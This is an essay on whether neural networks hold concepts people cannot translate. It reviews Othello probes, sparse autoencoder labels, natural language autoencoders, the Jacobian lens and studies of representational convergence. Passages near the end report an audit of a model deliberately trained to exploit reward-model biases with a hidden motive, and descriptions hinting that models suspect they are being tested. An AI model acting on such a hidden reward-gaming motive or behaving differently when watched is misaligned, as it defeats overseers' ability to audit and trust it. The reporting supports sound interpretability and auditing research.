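The mathematics is correct, but nearly all of these subsets are arbitrary, like a list of telephone numbers picked from the directory by coin toss. Any distinction that a network computes has a finite description, because the network's program and weights are finite. The description might be "the states in which this program, run with these weights, gives a reading above 0.5", which is exact, though it may not be illuminating. So the argument can't show that any network uses a distinction that nobody could describe.

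Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge that real networks have only finitely many states, so the argument becomes one about the length of descriptions. Suppose a layer holds 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each, giving it $2^{65{,}536}$ possible states. Specifying an arbitrary set of those states generally takes a yes or a no for every state, which is more than any computer could ever store. Specifying a direction and a threshold takes only 4,097 numbers, or about 8 kilobytes. Specifying which *inputs* push the activation past the threshold would also require the weights of all the earlier layers, which might come to several gigabytes.

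Like the people describing it, the network couldn't use a typical arbitrary subset, because it would have nowhere to store the rule. Pierucci and colleagues don't claim that it could, and they say it is an empirical question which distinctions a model represents. But then their theorem gives no reason to expect any particular answer.

Two things matter: how long the description is and whether people could learn the distinction. A shorter description doesn't always make a distinction easier to learn. An exact rule for recognising dogs from pixel values would be enormously long, yet toddlers learn to recognise dogs. The rule "the number of black pixels is prime" is very short, but nobody could learn to see at a glance whether a photograph satisfies it.

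Which of a network's concepts people can learn depends on the people as well as the network. Researchers can test whether people can learn a concept by teaching it to them and then giving them new cases, as Schut and colleagues did. Failure after a few lessons would be weak evidence that a concept is unlearnable, since even experts may need a great many examples. The hardest distinctions to learn are perhaps those that combine thousands of weak cues. A person could apply such a distinction with a computer without ever being able to predict the result. Davidson's argument against untranslatable languages doesn't rule this out, because it is about whole speakers and allows that we may fail to grasp particular concepts.

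### Causes, effects and neighbours

A researcher could know that a direction is active on certain mathematical proofs, pieces of music and social situations. She could also know which other features lie near it, and that strengthening it changes the model's choice of words and the way it plans. Pierucci and colleagues describe a case like this and think there would still be no short answer to what the direction represents.

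A researcher who knows some of the causes and effects of a direction in a network, but can't say briefly what it means, may already have partly interpreted it. According to many theories, what a state represents depends on what it correlates with, what it causes, or both. If one of those theories is right, someone who knew everything about the direction's causes and effects would have nothing left to discover about its meaning. People learn words similarly. Someone who moves to the Netherlands and hears the word "gezelligheid" gradually finds out which evenings have it, what people do when an evening lacks it, and how it differs from comfort or friendship. She doesn't need a further step to grasp the meaning. On this view, the researcher lacks only a word for what the direction represents. It would also be hard for a representation to be untranslatable, because researchers could begin to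 interpret anything they could locate and change.

A sceptic would reply that she has only a catalogue. She can't tell from a record of ten thousand passages that activate the direction whether the next passage will, and several incompatible descriptions may fit that record equally well. Knowing the direction's neighbours helps only if she understands those neighbours. Someone could memorise every position in which AlphaZero moved its bishop to g5 and still have no idea why it made that move.

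Whether a researcher understands a direction in a network probably depends on what she can predict. If she can tell, without running the network, which new passages will activate the direction and what will follow, she understands it to that extent, even if she has no word for it. The grandmasters managed something like this on nearly half of the new puzzles. If she has to run the network every time, she has located the direction but not interpreted it. A representation would be untranslatable if her predictions never improved, however long she studied it, but no number of years without progress could prove that they never would.

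## Whether interpretability methods put human concepts in

Nobody has yet found a representation that people could never translate, but most interpretability methods would be unlikely to find one. Pierucci and colleagues point out that the methods usually start from a concept people already have. To train a probe, a researcher has to label the examples. Researchers also compare a network's units with a fixed list of visual concepts, or describe a personality trait in English and look for the direction that separates answers with the trait from answers without it. None of these methods can find a concept that the researchers didn't choose beforehand.

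The successes of interpretability methods are therefore a biased sample. Researchers have found sentiment, location, refusal and truth in language models partly because they looked for them. Perhaps non-human concepts seem to be missing only because researchers have been looking elsewhere. Pierucci and colleagues compare this with the puzzle, attributed to the physicist Enrico Fermi, of why nobody has seen any aliens in such a large universe.

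The argument is sound, but it shows only that we can't use the successes to estimate how much of a network is familiar. The rest could be familiar too, and Pierucci and colleagues accept that models trained on human writing should share many of our concepts. The argument also gives no reason to doubt the concepts researchers did find, just as it gives no reason to doubt that the people who completed the survey speak English.

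A more serious charge is imposition, where the method itself supplies the concept it reports, as a survey can supply answers by asking leading questions. To judge whether a method does this, we need to know where a human concept enters the procedure and what evidence could show that the concept is wrong.

### Black discs or my discs

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. For *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a network on 20 million games, each a list of random legal moves. The network was never shown a board or the rules, but the move it rated most likely was illegal only 0.01% of the time. It hadn't just memorised the games, because a network trained only on games that began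 with three of the four possible opening moves did almost as well.

To test whether the network tracked the board, the researchers trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20% of squares wrong, not much better than the roughly 27% for probes trained on a network with random weights. A non-linear probe, itself a small neural network, got only 1.7% wrong in the best layer, compared with about 26% on the random network. They concluded that the network represents the board, but not in a simple linear form.

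In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) used the same network but relabeled each disc as "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent.

| Probe | Labels | Accuracy in the best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| Non-linear | Black, white, empty | 98.7% |
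| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

The new labels suit the network's task. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) explains that the network has to predict moves for both players in turn, and that whether a move is legal depends only on which discs belong to the player making it.

A little algebra shows why a linear probe couldn't read the colours. Write $m = 1$ for a disc that is mine and $m = -1$ for one that is yours, and write $t = 1$ when black is to move and $t = -1$ when white is. If $c = 1$ means black and $c = -1$ means white, then

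$$c = m \times t$$

A linear probe can compute any weighted sum of $m$ and $t$, but not their product. A higher $m$ indicates a black disc on black's turn and a white disc on white's turn, so no single weight on $m$ works for both. About 53% of squares are empty, so a probe that identified every empty square and guessed the colour of the rest at random would score about 76%, very close to the linear probe's accuracy.

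Colour could be worked out from the information in the network, but the network apparently represented "mine" and "yours", and the non-linear probe did the multiplication that turned these into "black" and "white". This is a mild case of imposition, because the researchers had used the labels that come naturally to someone looking at a board.

Interventions didn't expose the mistake. Li and colleagues changed an activation until their probe classified one square as a different colour, then checked whether the network's predicted moves were legal on the altered board. Nanda and colleagues counted an average of 0.12 errors per position after these edits, compared with 2.72 without them. They counted 0.10 after their own edits, which used "mine" and "yours". The two kinds of edit gave similar results because, on any one turn, changing a disc from black to white is the same as changing it from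 mine to yours.

The simplicity of the edits is better evidence for "mine". Nanda and colleagues pushed the activation along a fixed direction for each square, while the earlier method had to work out each change separately. They also found components of the network that attend only to every other move, and so to one player's moves.

Even the idea that the network works out the board and then chooses a move is a human guess. From about the middle of the game, the network often works out the legal moves in an earlier layer than it works out the whole board. Editing its representation of the board still changes its predictions late in the game, so Nanda and colleagues suspect that it uses the board alongside some simpler method.

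### Whether the probe learned the labels

A powerful probe might also learn the labels by itself, even if the network doesn't represent them. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks to test for this. Suppose a probe identifies parts of speech from a language model's activations. For the control task, the researcher gives every word in the vocabulary a random category, so that "cat" is always a 3 and "run" is always a 7, and trains the same kind of probe to predict these categories. Nothing in its training would lead the model to represent these categories, so if the probe predicts them well, it must have memorised which word goes with which number.

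Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Linear probes were more selective than flexible non-linear probes, which tended to do well on both tasks. The non-linear probes' success with real parts of speech therefore wasn't good evidence about the model.

The Othello researchers' comparison with a random network tests whether training put the information there. Neither check is designed to catch the mistake about colours, because the non-linear probe could compute the colours by combining two things that the trained network does represent, without memorising anything. The same could happen with the labels "true" and "false" if a model represents something closely related to truth.

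Checking a probe cannot reveal a label that nobody has thought of. The Othello network's code looked non-linear until somebody thought to try "mine" and "yours", and it proved to be a simple code for that different concept. Those are ordinary human concepts. If the right concept had been one that people lack, the researchers might have kept the non-linear probe, which scored very well.

### Coffee and coffins

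Sparse autoencoders build their dictionaries without labels, so human concepts enter only when somebody names the entries. A large dictionary has far too many entries to name by hand. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, describe the usual automated procedure:

1. A language model reads passages that activate the entry and writes a short description of it.
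2. A language model uses this description to predict how active the entry will be on other passages.
3. The correlation between the predicted and the actual activity becomes the description's score.

The score does test the description, since a bad one usually leads to bad predictions. But a description that fails only in rare cases can still score well. Suppose an entry responds to every word containing "coff", and of 100 sampled passages that activate it, 97 mention coffee and three mention coffins. Someone who predicts its activity from the label "coffee" will be right nearly every time.

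Ronge and colleagues found an entry like this in Llama 3.1 8B. Its automatic label was "references to coffee", but it also responded to "coffin". They suppressed the entry and gave the model a sentence about five people at a funeral lowering something. The model would normally have continued with "coffin", but it wrote words like "casket" instead. If the entry had represented coffee, suppressing it should not have changed how the model continued the sentence. Another entry, supposedly about exposure to hazards or influential experiences, also responded to a camera's exposure setting.

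Other labels fit their entries well. Another coffee entry, from a middle layer, responded to coffee in English, German and Japanese. Strengthening it changed the favourite drink the model named from a margarita to coffee. Ronge and colleagues present their cases as illustrations, not a representative sample, so the cases don't show how common bad labels are.

In the coffin case, the labelling model described a spelling pattern as a topic. Readers make the same mistake because they notice what a passage is about before its letters. The correct description, "words containing 'coff'", is also a human concept, so the case is evidence that labels can be wrong, not that the contents are alien.

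Naming also brings back the biased sample. An entry that represents something people have no concept for will probably get a vague description and a low score. If researchers then study only the high-scoring entries, they will discard the ones that might be unfamiliar. Pierucci and colleagues similarly complain that researchers judge even methods without labels by whether people can name what the methods find.

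### Turning activations into sentences

In May 2026, researchers at Anthropic published a method, the natural language autoencoder, that produces paragraphs of English instead of dictionary entries (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). It uses two language models, which both start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer takes in an activation and writes a description of it. The reconstructor reads only the description and tries to produce the original activation.

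Write $h$ for the original activation, $z$ for the description and $\hat{h}(z)$ for the activation that the reconstructor produces. Training tries to minimise the average squared distance between the original and the reconstruction:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h - \hat{h}(z) \rVert_2^2\right]$$

The reconstructor learns by adjusting its weights to get closer to $h$. The verbalizer learns by trial and error. It writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes it more likely to write the kind that leads to a good reconstruction. Researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained, where $\bar{h}$ is the average activation:

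$$1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert_2^2\right]}$$

A score of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than guessing the average activation every time, and a score of 1 means it is perfect. The autoencoders that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues evaluated scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

The loss does not require the description to be readable, or even to be about the activation. The two models could develop a private code, and in some early experiments the text became gibberish while the reconstructions improved. To prevent this, the researchers first trained both models on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. During the main training, they also penalized drift in the verbalizer's choice of words.

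Human concepts enter through the summaries, and the penalty helps keep them there. The researchers asked Claude to say what a language model reading a text must be "thinking about", rather than just to summarize the text. This request, which they admit "deliberately leads the witness", introduces biases they haven't studied carefully. Training on the summaries alone gives a score of 0.3 to 0.4, and even the summaries' style, short paragraphs with topic headings, survives the rest of the training.

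Paraphrasing the description, reordering its points or translating it into French makes the reconstruction only slightly worse. This is good evidence that most of the information is in the ordinary meaning of the words, not in a code hidden in the phrasing.

But the descriptions contain many false details. The verbalizer wrongly described a passage about Korean historical records as mentioning a particular chronicle. Broad claims about the subject were more often true than specific ones, and so were claims that recurred in the descriptions of several neighbouring words. Deleting a true claim usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether any individual claim was true. The rate of false claims stayed roughly the same throughout training, even as the reconstructions improved. A false detail on the right subject may still lead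 to roughly the right activation.

The researchers also edited descriptions to see whether the model's behaviour would change. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ends "had to grab it", and the description suggested that it planned to use "rabbit" as the rhyme. They replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese", ran both versions of the description through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the results to the model's activation. This worked about half the time, and some of the new endings were odd. The researchers suggest that the plan may matter more in another layer, may be spread over several words, or may be partly lost in reconstruction.

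Another experiment shows that adding something derived from a word, such as "mouse", can do more than make the model more likely to write that word. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but its instructions indicated that even numbers would earn a reward, and it usually gave an even one. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and added the difference, the model gave odd numbers more often than when they added a random vector, even though the edit didn't specify which number to choose. However, the model's original behaviour depended on small details of the setup, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

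A good reconstruction wouldn't show that the content is human. Suppose the model has a concept like the one Pierucci and colleagues imagine, which covers deceptive promises, surprising chords and exceptions to legal rules. The verbalizer might list these three topics, and the reconstructor might rebuild the activation perfectly from the list, because both began as copies of a model with that concept. A reader would recognize each topic but miss what connects them. Paraphrasing the list wouldn't reveal the connection, since the paraphrase would mention the same topics.

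### Whose knowledge is in the description

A verbalizer is a language model with knowledge of its own, so its descriptions may come from that knowledge instead of from the activation. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested this on two earlier methods. Patchscopes inserts an activation into a model without special training, and LIT trains a model to answer questions about activations. Neither method involves reconstruction, so the results may not apply to natural language autoencoders.

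The first test reused questions from earlier evaluations of these methods, such as which currency a country uses. A model that saw only the original text and no activations answered the same questions. With Llama 3.1 8B, it got 64% right on average, the same as LIT and well ahead of Patchscopes at 38%. A verbalizer could therefore do well on these questions without revealing anything about the model beyond the text it was reading.

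A better test needs facts that the model under study knows and the verbalizer doesn't. Millicent Li and her colleagues invented people with a country, a favourite food, a favourite sport and other details, and trained only the model under study on their biographies. In one set, the details fitted the stereotype suggested by each person's name. In a second, they shuffled the details among the people, and in a third, both the names and the details were fantasy. LIT named the right country for 72% of the people in the stereotyped set, 3% in the shuffled set and none in the fantasy set.

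LIT's answers seem to have been based on the names. On the shuffled set, the verbalizers' answers matched the old stereotyped details better than the ones the model had learned. In a reverse test, the verbalizers had learned the invented facts about the fantasy people, but the model had not. A faithful description of the model would contain none of those facts, yet the verbalizers' answers matched them between 12% and 50% of the time. Some of these answers were probably correct by chance, since each question had at most ten possible answers.

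This is much clearer evidence of imposition than the Othello case, because the verbalizers reported things the model didn't know. The failures on the fantasy set are harder to interpret. A linear probe later trained on a larger version of that set did no better overall than the verbalizers, so the activations may not have held those facts in an easily readable form.

Natural language autoencoders avoid one cause of the problem, since the verbalizer starts as a copy of the model it describes and so has the same knowledge. But this also makes the problem harder to detect, because a fact in the verbalizer's description may come from the activation or from the verbalizer's own knowledge, and the two will usually agree.

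### Reading activations as single words

Anthropic researchers published the Jacobian lens in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The lens is a way to find which words an activation disposes a model to say, either immediately or later, and it doesn't need a verbalizer.

Suppose we slightly change one number in an activation at layer $\ell$. This will slightly change the numbers in the model's final layer, both at the current position $t$ in the text and at later positions $t'$. A Jacobian is a table of how much each final number changes for each number we could alter. The researchers average this table over all the positions in a thousand texts:

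$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

They then multiply any activation by the average table and treat the result as if it came from the final layer:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\left(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\right)$$

Here norm rescales the numbers, $W_U$ is the matrix the model uses to convert a final activation into a score for every item in its vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The averaging matters because an activation might lead to a word in one text for reasons specific to that text. The result is a ranked list of words. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 reads "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the list includes "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

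With this method, the human concepts come from the vocabulary, a list of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The lens ranks these tokens for any activation it receives. "Prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in a text, can appear only as the separate tokens "prompt" and "injection". A concept with no word could appear only as scattered related words, if at all.

The lists aren't always readable, which is some reassurance that the method doesn't make everything look meaningful. They are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the model's layers, and even in later layers the researchers sometimes couldn't make sense of the top words. They don't know whether these lists reflect errors in the averaging, concepts with no single-word name, or content they failed to recognise.

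By one measure, the lens also leaves out at least 90% of a model's activity in the layers the researchers studied. They approximated each activation by a combination of word directions, typically about 25. This explained at most 10% more of the variance than the same number of random directions.

Activity outside the lens can include ordinary concepts, so it doesn't follow that 90% of the model is alien. For example, the model can continue a passage with line breaks in the right places, which requires some record of line length, but no numbers appear in the lens while it does this. When somebody asks how long a line is, numbers appear, and the model answers "46". Swapping the numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties changes its answer to "65" but doesn't move the line breaks, so the record of line length used to place them is outside the lens. The researchers also report that most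 of the dictionary entries outside the lens concern grammar and bookkeeping, although this depends on the labels people gave those entries.

The small part of a representation that the lens can translate into words has a large effect on the model's output. In one experiment, researchers asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and name it. They split each item's representation into the translatable part, which had about 6% or 7% of the variance, and the rest. When they swapped only the translatable part for another item's, the new item was among the model's five most likely answers 59% of the time, compared with 5% when they swapped only the rest. This isn't very surprising, because the researchers defined the lens by its effects on words. A similar experiment on questions with an unstated intermediate step is more informative. Swapping the translatable part changed the final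 answer as expected 61% of the time, compared with 28% for the rest.

### What successful tests rule out

The best reply to the objection that interpretability methods impose human concepts on a network is that the concepts researchers find often let them predict what it will do. Replacing "spider" with "ant" in the network's activations changes its answer about the number of legs from eight to six, which shouldn't happen if the lens had only attached the word "spider" to a meaningless activation. Across fifty such questions, replacing the intermediate concept with a random alternative made Sonnet 4.5 give the matching answer 70% of the time. This also worked in earlier layers than replacing the answer itself did, so the direction for "ant" wasn't just a direction for "six".

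Descriptions have also led researchers to facts they could confirm elsewhere. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The autoencoder's descriptions kept suggesting that the user's first language was Russian, well before the model wrote any Russian. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues guessed that somebody had translated questions in the training data into English but left the answers in Russian, and they later found examples of this.

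Some evidence suggests that whether a verbalizer mentions dramatic ideas depends on what it is given. Its descriptions sometimes suggest that a model suspects it is being tested, although the model doesn't say so. Such descriptions appeared in only two of fifty transcripts of ordinary coding work, and both were conversations about designing tests. They appeared in more than 5% of transcripts for ten of the sixteen tests examined. Rewriting test questions to look more realistic made them less common or left their frequency unchanged.

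The most striking evidence comes from an audit of a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit the supposed biases of reward models, which score answers during training. For instance, it added chocolate to recipes because its training data included made-up documents about an Oxford study that found reward models favored this. AI agents then had to find out why the model behaved oddly. Agents with the natural language autoencoder could identify the hidden motive without seeing any of the model's training data, while sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help.

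The idea of reward-model bias came from neither the auditing agent nor the general text used to train the autoencoder. But the verbalizer began as a copy of the audited model, so it had also learned about the made-up study and could have been repeating that, like the verbalizers that had learned about the fantasy people. A good reason to doubt this is that an autoencoder trained on a later layer often mentioned particular biases but not reward models, although it presumably began with the same learned information. So the descriptions seem to depend on the activation. Even if the verbalizer was repeating what it had learned, the auditors found out something true about what the model had learned, though not necessarily about what it was using at that moment.

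These results make it very hard to believe that the human concepts found by interpretability methods all come from the methods themselves. A concept that existed only in the probe, the label or the verbalizer wouldn't change a model's answers in the expected way or lead researchers to faulty training data.

Edits are much weaker evidence against labels that are nearly right. On any one turn, "black" and "mine" predict the same result for an edit, and "coffee" and "coff" differ only for unusual words. To separate two such labels, a researcher has to think of a case where they disagree, as Ronge and colleagues did with the funeral. She can do this when both labels name human concepts. If the correct label names a concept she lacks, she won't know which cases to try, although unexplained failures may be a sign that something is wrong. For example, half of the attempts to turn the rabbit into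 a mouse failed, and nobody knows exactly why.

The tests don't correct the bias in the sample, because researchers can test only the concepts they have already named. The audit doesn't correct it either, because its planted motive came from documents written in English. Finding that motive showed that the method can recover a human concept that is present, but not that it would notice a non-human one. For a fairer sample, researchers would have to choose representations by their effects on the network before checking whether anyone could name them, then report how many nobody could. The researchers who built the Jacobian lens found word lists they couldn't understand, but they haven't yet counted them.

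## Whether networks converge on shared concepts

Nobody has counted the representations that people can't name. One indirect reason to expect few of them is that networks and people model the same world, and anything that models it may arrive at the same concepts. If so, a researcher could expect to find the concept "tree" in a network for the same reason that she expects to find a word for it in a foreign language.

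### Concepts that the world suggests

The alignment researcher John Wentworth calls this idea the natural abstraction hypothesis. On his account, an abstraction of one part of the world summarises the information about it that matters far away. A box of gas contains a vast number of molecules, but someone across the room who wonders whether it will burst needs to know little more than its temperature and pressure. According to the hypothesis, most human concepts are small summaries of this kind, and a wide range of minds and learning systems arrive at roughly the same ones.

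In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove that, under certain conditions, translation is possible between two agents who make the same predictions but explain them with different hidden variables. Suppose someone tosses a bent coin thousands of times in the morning and thousands more in the afternoon. Ann thinks in terms of the coin's probability of landing heads, and Ben in terms of the odds. Ann's variable can be worked out from either batch alone. Ben's variable accounts for everything the batches have in common, so once he knows it, learning the morning's results wouldn't help him predict the afternoon's.

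When Ben's variable is held fixed, the two batches are independent of each other, yet each determines Ann's variable. Two independent things can both determine the same quantity only if that quantity doesn't vary, so Ben's variable must determine Ann's. If the conditions hold only approximately, so does the result. But the result assumes that the agents agree on what they will observe, so it doesn't apply to a network that predicts better than people do.

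Even people don't always share concepts. In the discussion of Wentworth's *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, one commenter describes traditional Polynesian navigators, who sail between two islands by imagining a third and tracking its position against the stars. Some anthropologists assumed the third island was an emergency refuge, although it sometimes didn't exist. Another commenter accepts that useful abstractions exist but doubts that there is only one good set.

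Wentworth replies that not every mind uses every natural abstraction. People on a tropical island, for example, may never need a concept of snow. He claims that natural abstractions are well separated, so two people who both have a concept of snow won't have slightly different ones. This would explain how people can learn a word from a few examples. This version of the hypothesis allows for non-human concepts, since a network might use a natural abstraction that people have never needed or haven't yet thought of, just as some ancient cultures had no concept of zero.

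### Measuring agreement between networks

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks trained for different purposes and on different kinds of data, such as pictures and text, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of things. In this analogy, photographs and sentences are the shadows, and the networks supposedly learn about the things that cast them.

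"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" suggests three causes of convergence. The more tasks a network has to perform, the fewer representations work for all of them. Larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, if there is one. Training also favours simple solutions.

One can't compare two networks' activations number by number, because their axes differ. Huh and colleagues compare which items each network treats as similar. They take pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. For each picture $i$, they find the $k$ pictures with the nearest activations in a vision model, $N_V(i)$, and for its caption the $k$ nearest captions in a language model, $N_L(i)$. The score is the average proportion that the two lists share:

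$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_V(i)\cap N_L(i)|}{k}$$

Language models that predicted text better tended to be more closely aligned with vision models. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks also resembled one another more. But alignment between vision and language models reached only 0.16 out of 1. This means they shared an average of 1.6 of ten nearest neighbours in a set of 1,024 pictures, compared with about 0.1 by chance. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

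They also prove convergence for an idealised case, in which a network learns which observations tend to occur close together in time. It ends up with a representation $f$ in which the similarity of two observations depends on how much more often they occur together than chance would predict:

$$\langle f(a), f(b)\rangle = \log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)} + c$$

If every event has exactly one picture and one description, and no two events share either, the right-hand side of the equation is the same for pictures and for text. Real pictures and descriptions don't meet this condition. No sentence conveys everything about a total solar eclipse, for example, and it is hard to photograph a belief in freedom of speech. Huh and colleagues acknowledge this limit and report that more detailed captions improved alignment. The proof also determines only the similarities between observations. Applying the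 same rotation to every activation leaves these similarities unchanged, so the proof doesn't establish which directions are features.

### Correcting for size

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) argue that much of the apparent convergence comes from the size of the networks. Measures that compare the overall arrangement of activations give a positive score even to unrelated networks, and the score rises with the number of neurons. Researchers also usually report the best match between any two layers. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs of layers and two 48-layer networks have 2,304, so deeper networks have more chances to score highly by luck.

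To correct for this, they shuffle the captions so that they no longer belong to the pictures, find the best match again, and repeat this many times. They then choose a threshold $c$ that shuffled scores rarely exceed, and turn the original score $s$ into

$$\max\left(\frac{s-c}{1-c},\,0\right)$$

Gröger and colleagues tested 204 pairs of vision and language models. For one common global measure, the correlation between the score and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after the correction. For the nearest-neighbour measure, it stayed near 0.85. The networks' representations became more alike in which items were neighbours, but not in how far apart the items were. Gröger and colleagues say this refines the Platonic hypothesis without refuting it, and they name their weaker version after Aristotle.

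You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, reply that this comparison mixes up two differences between the measures. The nearest-neighbour measure is local and ignores distances, whereas the global measures depend on distances. So they devised a global measure that ignores distances too. For each network, they join all the items into the tree whose links have the shortest total length, then count the links that two networks' trees share. Agreement on links survived the correction and generally grew with the models' ability, but it weakened both locally and globally when they also required the distances to match.

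At least half the links in such a tree join an item to its nearest neighbour, so their measure is less global than it sounds and may partly count local agreement again. Still, in both studies, agreement on which items resemble each other is much stronger than agreement on distances. An interpreter may not need the distances, just as a passenger can use an underground map that isn't to scale.

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that reported alignment may partly reflect spurious correlations. Shuffling the captions controls for chance correlations, but it doesn't show what a representation is about. Two networks could group the same beach photographs together, one because they show the sea and the other because they are mostly blue.

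### Translating without examples

If two networks organise texts similarly enough, it should be possible to translate between them without being told which activations correspond. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, did this with text embeddings, lists of numbers that summarise a whole passage. They gave their system, vec2vec, a million embeddings from one model and a million from another, made from different passages. It converts both kinds into a shared space and then into either model's format. Training imposes four requirements:

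- Another network, trained to spot translated embeddings, shouldn't be able to tell them from real ones.
- Translating an embedding to the other model's format and back should return the original.
- Converting an embedding into the shared space and back to its own format should also return the original.
- Two passages should be as similar after translation as before.

For one pair of models, dropping either the round trip between formats or the similarity requirement cut exact matches from 91% to zero. A match is exact if the translation is closest to the embedding of the same passage, out of 8,192 real embeddings from the target model. Random guessing would rank the right embedding about 4,096th on average.

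| Translation | Text | Exact matches | Average rank of the right embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite to GTR | Questions and Wikipedia answers | 99% | 1.2 |
| E5 to GTR | Questions and Wikipedia answers | 82% | 2.6 |
| Granite to GTR | Medical records | 60% | 23 |
| GTR to E5 | Medical records | 1% | 1,414 |
| CLIP to Granite | Questions and Wikipedia answers | 72% | 4.5 |
| GTE to CLIP | Questions and Wikipedia answers | 0% | 3,233 |

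Across all 20 pairings of the five text-only models, exact matches on the first kind of text ranged from 82% to 100%. Some of those pairings were easy because the models shared a base network and their embeddings matched without translation. The results were much less consistent for medical records and for CLIP, which learned partly from images. Training is also unstable, so Jha and colleagues ran it several times and kept the best attempt.

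The translations preserve meaning as well as position. A tool designed for ordinary embeddings recovered some information from the translated embeddings of up to 80% of a set of company emails.

This is impressive evidence of shared structure. Truth values alone can't rule out Putnam's permutations, but vec2vec usually found the right correspondence for text-only models because it also had to preserve similarities. However, all these models learned from human writing, and Jha and colleagues' conjecture covers only networks trained on the same kind of data with the same objective. Translating between two models also doesn't require anyone to understand their features, so vec2vec could carry over a feature that no person understands just as easily as it carries over one for "refund".

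### Translating whales

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2022), in *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication*, ask when translation into English could work without examples. They imagine a mermaid who is fluent in English and in the language of sperm whales, and count her translations as correct. The learner has whale messages $x_1, \dots, x_m$, a family of possible translators $f_\theta$, and a prior $\rho$ that rates how plausible an English text would be as a translation. It chooses the translator whose output is most plausible overall:

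$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_{\theta}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\log\frac{1}{\rho(f_\theta(x_i))}$$

They illustrate the idea with three Welsh sentences, "bwytaodd siarc siarc", "bwytaodd siarc eog" and "bwytaodd eog bennog". Suppose we know that sharks eat sharks and salmon, and that salmon eat herring. "Bwytaodd" is in every sentence, so it probably means "eat". "Siarc" appears twice in one sentence, and "sharks" is the only English word that does, so "siarc" matches "shark". Then "eog" is salmon and "bennog" is herring.

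The prior does the work of the principle of charity, since it favours translations on which the whales talk sense. A translator that renders "reef" as "ocean basin" will sooner or later have the whales reporting turtles at the basin, where turtles don't live. In one of their models, the error rate is at most of the order of

$$\frac{\log|\Theta|}{\alpha\,\min(m,|T|)}$$

Here $|\Theta|$ is the number of possible translators, $|T|$ measures the size of the whales' language, and $\alpha$ is the fraction of texts that are nonsense in both languages. A richer language is easier to translate, because a wrong translator has more opportunities to produce nonsense. The paper tests the theory only on artificial languages.

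The theory assumes that the correct translator is in the family, that different messages have different translations, and that the prior doesn't rule out any correct translation. All three assumptions are doubtful for non-human concepts. Whales perceive by sonar, and if the mermaid had to translate a hundred different messages as "(something about echolocation)", the second assumption would fail, although Goldwasser and colleagues sketch an extension for such cases. If a correct translation sounds absurd in English, the learner will prefer a plausible mistake. So the theory explains how to find a translation if one exists, but not whether one exists. It also leaves a puzzle about two beings who talk through a faulty translator and both find the conversation perfectly natural.

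### From agreeing with each other to agreeing with us

Convergence between networks would support an argument about people along these lines:

1. Networks with different designs and training come to represent things alike.
2. They do so because of the structure of the world.
3. People model the same world.
4. So networks and people have the same concepts.

The studies of neighbours moderately support the first premise. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that their results depend on the inputs as well as the networks. Those inputs were pictures that people chose and captions that people wrote.

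The second premise is less secure. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that researchers often try to build systems that resemble people, and that the available hardware favours some designs over others. Either could make networks alike. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) reports evidence of convergence among networks that model an environment, but finds limits that depend on the networks' architecture. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations align but argues that there is no good reason to say they are approaching some deeper reality.

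The third premise leaves out differences in what people and networks observe. *Abstractions are not Natural* describes two systems with the same goals, one with a colour camera and one with a black-and-white camera. We wouldn't expect the second to learn "blue". People and networks may also differ in their purposes. Huh and colleagues limit their argument to systems that perform many tasks, because a system that only predicts protein structures might do better with shortcuts.

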